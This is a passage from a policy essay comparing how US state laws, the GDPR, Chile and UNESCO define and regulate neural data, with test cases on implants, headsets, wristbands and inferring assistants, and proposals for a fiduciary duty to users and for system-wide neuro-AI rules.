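Girardi won without showing that anyone had decoded a private thought, which helps people who worry about what a future decoder could extract from old recordings. But Chilean rulings formally bind only the parties, so another headset owner would have to bring a new case.

### How five American states define neural data

By mid-2025, four US states had passed laws on neural data, each with its own definition of the term, as Victory explains in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (2025). Vermont became the fifth in June 2026, according to *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

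| State | Nervous system covered | Further limit on the definition | What companies need | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | Only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone | Consent | August 2024 |
| California | Central and peripheral | Nothing inferred from non-neural information | No consent, but users can limit some uses | January 2025 |
| Montana | Central and peripheral | No physical effects of neural activity, such as movement | Consent, and separate consent for new purposes | October 2025 |
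| Connecticut | Central only | None | Consent, and a use that fits the purpose | July 2026 |
| Vermont | Central only | None | Consent, and a use that fits the purpose | January 2028 |

Colorado requires companies to treat brain recordings as sensitive data when they use them to log people in. It may not require this when companies use the same recordings to estimate people's moods, although the state's ordinary privacy rules still apply.

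The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is all the other nerves. When California proposed to cover both, the industry group TechNet objected. It argued that peripheral nerves can't reveal inner thoughts, and that because every visible action depends on these nerves, even data about how someone moves a mouse might count as sensitive. The mouse example shows a real drafting problem. The claim about inner thoughts is less convincing, because a sensor might detect a movement that someone began but stopped before an observer could see it.

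### What California's exclusion does

California protects information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", if it is "not inferred from nonneural information". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024), an official analysis of the bill, explains that all human behaviour results from nervous system activity, so without the exclusion almost any measurement of a person could be sensitive. The committee gives pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples of non-neural information.

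The committee counts fMRI and near-infrared recordings as neural, even though they measure changes in the blood. It therefore includes indirect measurements of neurons but excludes the later effects of neural activity on the body.

Two companies could learn the same thing under different rules. If one estimates a driver's tiredness from EEG and another from a camera pointed at the driver's eyes, only the first company's recordings are neural data. Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, writing for companies that handle such data, describe the distinction between direct measurement and inference as central to legal compliance.

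It is less clear whether the law covers a conclusion drawn from a brain recording. If software infers from EEG that a driver is tired, the exclusion for information inferred from non-neural data doesn't apply. But a court might decide that the measurement generated only the EEG, and that the software generated the conclusion. A conclusion based on both EEG and browsing history would be even harder to classify.

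Such conclusions would have some protection. The California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) counts inferences as personal information when they are used to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. Sensitive information gets stronger protection, so it still matters whether the conclusions are classified as sensitive.

### A workplace ban and a stalled federal bill

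In the first six weeks of 2026, legislators in six states introduced nine bills to regulate neural data, according to a survey by Cooley (2026). Virginia's bill failed in February, according to LegiList's *HB 654* (2026). One of Vermont's bills, H.814, passed in May after losing its enforceable provisions. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought but places no duties on companies. Under the act, an advisory council is to propose definitions and protections by 15 January 2027.

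California went further for employees. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer employees' emotional states, and sets a penalty of up to $500 for each violation.

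AB 1883's ban on inferring emotions applies whatever the sensor, so an employer can't avoid it by replacing a headset with a webcam, as it might with the ban on collecting neural data. But the law doesn't cover every mental state. Software that predicts from emails which employees plan to resign would probably be legal if it didn't estimate their emotions. An awkwardly worded provision also allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which an employer might cite to defend a headset that monitors drivers for fatigue.

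No federal law deals specifically with neural data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the agency judges them case by case and can't regulate medical devices directly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those devices.

Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the FTC to study neural data and report within a year, but would not itself give users new rights over their recordings. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025), the study would also cover related data that can reveal cognitive, emotional or psychological states. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in a Senate committee in mid-2026. The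 bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### European law and the UNESCO recommendation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to brain recordings even though it doesn't mention neural data. Companies need a legal basis to process this information and must not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The GDPR generally treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if researchers provide safeguards.

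Stricter rules apply to recordings that reveal certain kinds of information, such as a person's health, political opinions or sexual orientation. An EEG trace that shows signs of epilepsy would qualify, but a decoded thought about lunch probably wouldn't, even if it felt private to the person.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. In 2022, it held that they include data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a spouse's name from which a person's sexual orientation can be inferred. In 2024, it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer might be buying them for someone else. European law therefore covers some inferences from behaviour that American neural-data laws do not cover.

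UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data that someone could use to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. It does not legally bind governments, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it.

### Four test cases

The table shows how these definitions apply to four situations under American and European law, and under Chile's amendment where it is relevant.

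| Case | Law most likely to apply | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical implant outputs an unintended thought | US clinical-trial rules; the GDPR | Informed consent, safeguards and reports of serious unexpected problems | How reliable the gate must be |
| A headset maker stores recordings and decodes them later | State neural-data laws; the GDPR; Chile's amendment | A use that fits the original purpose, and often consent | Whether better decoding is a new purpose |
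| A wristband infers a movement the user held back | Possibly California's neural-data law; the GDPR | In California, a right to limit some uses; in the EU, a legal basis | Whether muscle signals are neural data |
| An assistant infers a health condition from browsing | State health-data laws; California's privacy law; the GDPR | Often consent, unless the user's request makes the processing necessary | When a guess becomes health data |

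Speech implants are still in clinical trials, so trial rules matter most in the first case. In the US, researchers must tell the FDA about unanticipated serious problems that affect participants' rights, safety or welfare. A private remark spoken aloud in front of the user's family might qualify, but if the trial plan lists stray output as a risk, the problem may not count as unanticipated. The rules also set no limit on how often a gate may open by mistake.

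State neural-data laws offer little protection here. California exempts information from clinical trials that follow federal research rules, and Vermont exempts health information already covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA governs how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use and disclose records. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) considers HIPAA's protection of neural data minimal. HIPAA is hard to apply when a patient's own device speaks a sentence in the patient's living room, because no hospital has disclosed anything. The GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their systems, which could support a requirement for a gate, but it sets no specific standard for speech BCIs.

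Neural-data laws handle the headset case best. Suppose a company collects EEG to score its customers' concentration, and two years later it has a decoder that can estimate from those recordings which words they were reading. Using the decoder to target advertisements would probably break Vermont's rule that processing must be "reasonably necessary" for the original purpose. But if the company used it to improve the concentration score, it could argue that the purpose hadn't changed, even though it would be extracting much more from the recordings.

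Cooley sees a credible argument that a company may train AI on neural data to improve the product its customers signed up for. The firm is less sure whether a company could list advertising and data licensing among its purposes from the start and then claim both were necessary. A law based only on purpose gives companies a reason to describe their purposes broadly.

Whether a law applies can depend on a company's size. California's law covers businesses with more than about $25 million in annual revenue, those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. A headset maker with $10 million in revenue that kept all its recordings to itself could fall outside the law even with 200,000 users in the state. Vermont's law would apply once the company handled sensitive data from 3,000 consumers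 there, though only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

Deleting neural data would reduce the risk more reliably than arguing over a company's purposes. California's SB 44 would require businesses to delete neural data once it had served the purpose they collected it for. An Illinois bill, HB 5179, would give companies 30 days to delete a user's neural data after the user withdrew consent, and would require them to tell anyone who had received the data to delete it too. The California bill would not help if a company could describe its purpose as improving its products indefinitely, and the Illinois bill relies on users thinking to withdraw consent.

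Connecticut's and Vermont's neural-data rules don't cover the wristband because it doesn't measure the brain or spinal cord. California covers peripheral nerves, but the wristband detects electrical activity in muscles. A company could argue that this is motor activity, which the committee called non-neural. The wearer could reply that they didn't move, and that the signal is valuable only because it reveals a command from the nerves. That argument would be harder to make in Montana, which explicitly excludes motor activity. Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) lists wristbands among the devices that the bill would cover.

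If the wristband processed every signal itself and sent nothing to its maker, privacy laws might have little to regulate. That would protect the wearer from the company, but not from an accidental command. Someone who started to press "buy" and stopped could still end up with an order, and consumer law would help them more than a legal definition of neural data would.

Neural-data laws don't apply to the assistant, but some health-data laws do. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning. Companies need consent to collect this information unless they need it to provide a product or service the consumer requested. In California, information that a business collects and analyses concerning someone's health counts as sensitive, and users can limit its use to what an average consumer would reasonably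 expect. If an assistant is advertised as able to anticipate people's needs, the average consumer might reasonably expect it to use this information quite a lot.

Deciding when the assistant has inferred a condition is difficult. In the earlier example of two travel habits, the probability of a bowel condition was 29% after one habit and 89% after both. Under the European ruling on medicines, information can count as health data even when the inference is uncertain, but the ruling doesn't give a minimum probability. A law that applies only when a company identifies someone's illness could also miss an assistant that books the right seat without naming the illness.

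### Protecting inferences as well as signals

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what the law should regulate. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) notes that the law could target the data, the technology, the people who use or develop it, or the harm it causes. According to Scientific American, Farahany and Ienca fear that protecting only raw neural data is not enough, because companies could still sell what they infer from it.

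Laws that protect inferences would treat the headset and the camera alike if both revealed the same mental state. Washington's health law and California's workplace ban show that legislators can write such rules for a particular kind of inference. A rule covering every inference about a person's mind would also apply to a shop that infers a customer's preferences to recommend a novel, and most customers wouldn't want to sign a consent form for that.

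Even under a narrower rule, giving consent can become tiresome. In Bloomberg Law's *Brain Data Companies Brace for Patchwork of Privacy Regulations*, Adam Molnar, a co-founder of the headset company Neurable, said that users originally had to opt in for every data point, but the company changed this because it was too burdensome. People who face dozens of requests may approve them all without reading any.

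A company might also have to infer an illness to find out whether its data reveal one. Legislators could avoid this by regulating only the inferences that companies store, disclose or act on. But they would have to cover proxies for a diagnosis too. Otherwise, an insurer could charge more to people who always book aisle seats and claim that it knew nothing about their health. Legislators would also need to keep protecting raw recordings from future decoders.

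### A duty to act in the user's interests

In a July 2025 preprint, Farahany and her colleagues proposed giving BCI developers a fiduciary duty to their users, Scientific American reports. Developers of both experimental devices and consumer products would have to act in users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must for their patients and clients. Farahany says she now worries more about what happens on the device than about where the data go afterwards.

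The proposal addresses the main weakness of privacy law in the implant case. A developer that released a decoder without checking whether it spoke private thoughts aloud could breach the duty even if no data left the device. The duty could also apply to a chatbot that steered users towards replies that benefited its maker. Developers couldn't avoid responsibility just by having users accept broad terms.

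Users' interests can conflict, however. A strict gate protects a user's privacy but slows conversation, and users will disagree about which matters more. A developer that decides for them could become paternalistic, while one that leaves every choice to them might end up relying on consent again. The most sensible reading of the duty is that developers should offer real choices, explain the risks and avoid settings that benefit the company at the user's expense.

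Company directors also have duties to shareholders, who may profit from data that users would rather keep private. A statute could put users' interests first, but somebody would have to enforce it. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licences, but BCI developers have no equivalent professional body. A duty to users would also do little for people who never became users, such as a friend whose words a chatbot processes to draft a reply. Because the duty would apply to BCI developers, it wouldn't cover an assistant that infers an illness from browsing unless legislators extended it.

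### Regulating the whole system

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, argues that rules about personal data are too narrow for what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures. These include the devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect brain data and reuse them in AI products. The group wants a coordinated response across many areas of regulation.

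This approach could catch problems that arise between companies. Suppose a headset maker collects recordings for a meditation app, a cloud company trains a general model on them, and an employer buys a product built on that model. Each company might follow the rules that apply to it, while nobody assesses what the employer can learn from the whole arrangement. A regulator that looked only at the headset maker's consent form could easily miss this.

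The group says that neuro-AI differs fundamentally from conventional digital systems because it could infer hidden mental states, adapt to people and influence them through continuous feedback. But Meta's Muse already infers unspoken goals and learns which prompts work on its user, without a brain sensor. This weakens the case for separate rules for neuro-AI, though it may strengthen the case for regulating both kinds of system together.

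A broad approach can also leave it unclear which regulator is responsible. Privacy, medical-device, consumer and employment regulators might each expect another to act, or might all demand similar paperwork from a small company. Sumner Norman, who runs the research non-profit Forest Neurotech, told Bloomberg Law that existing neural-data laws contain little that is unfamiliar to medical regulators. He worried more that preparing for hypothetical uses would add to the burden on a heavily regulated field.

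The European group accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and says rules should be proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities. This is reasonable, but regulators would need to know what each system can recover. For speech implants, they could begin by requiring developers to measure and report unintended output during everyday use, which current trials don't have to do.
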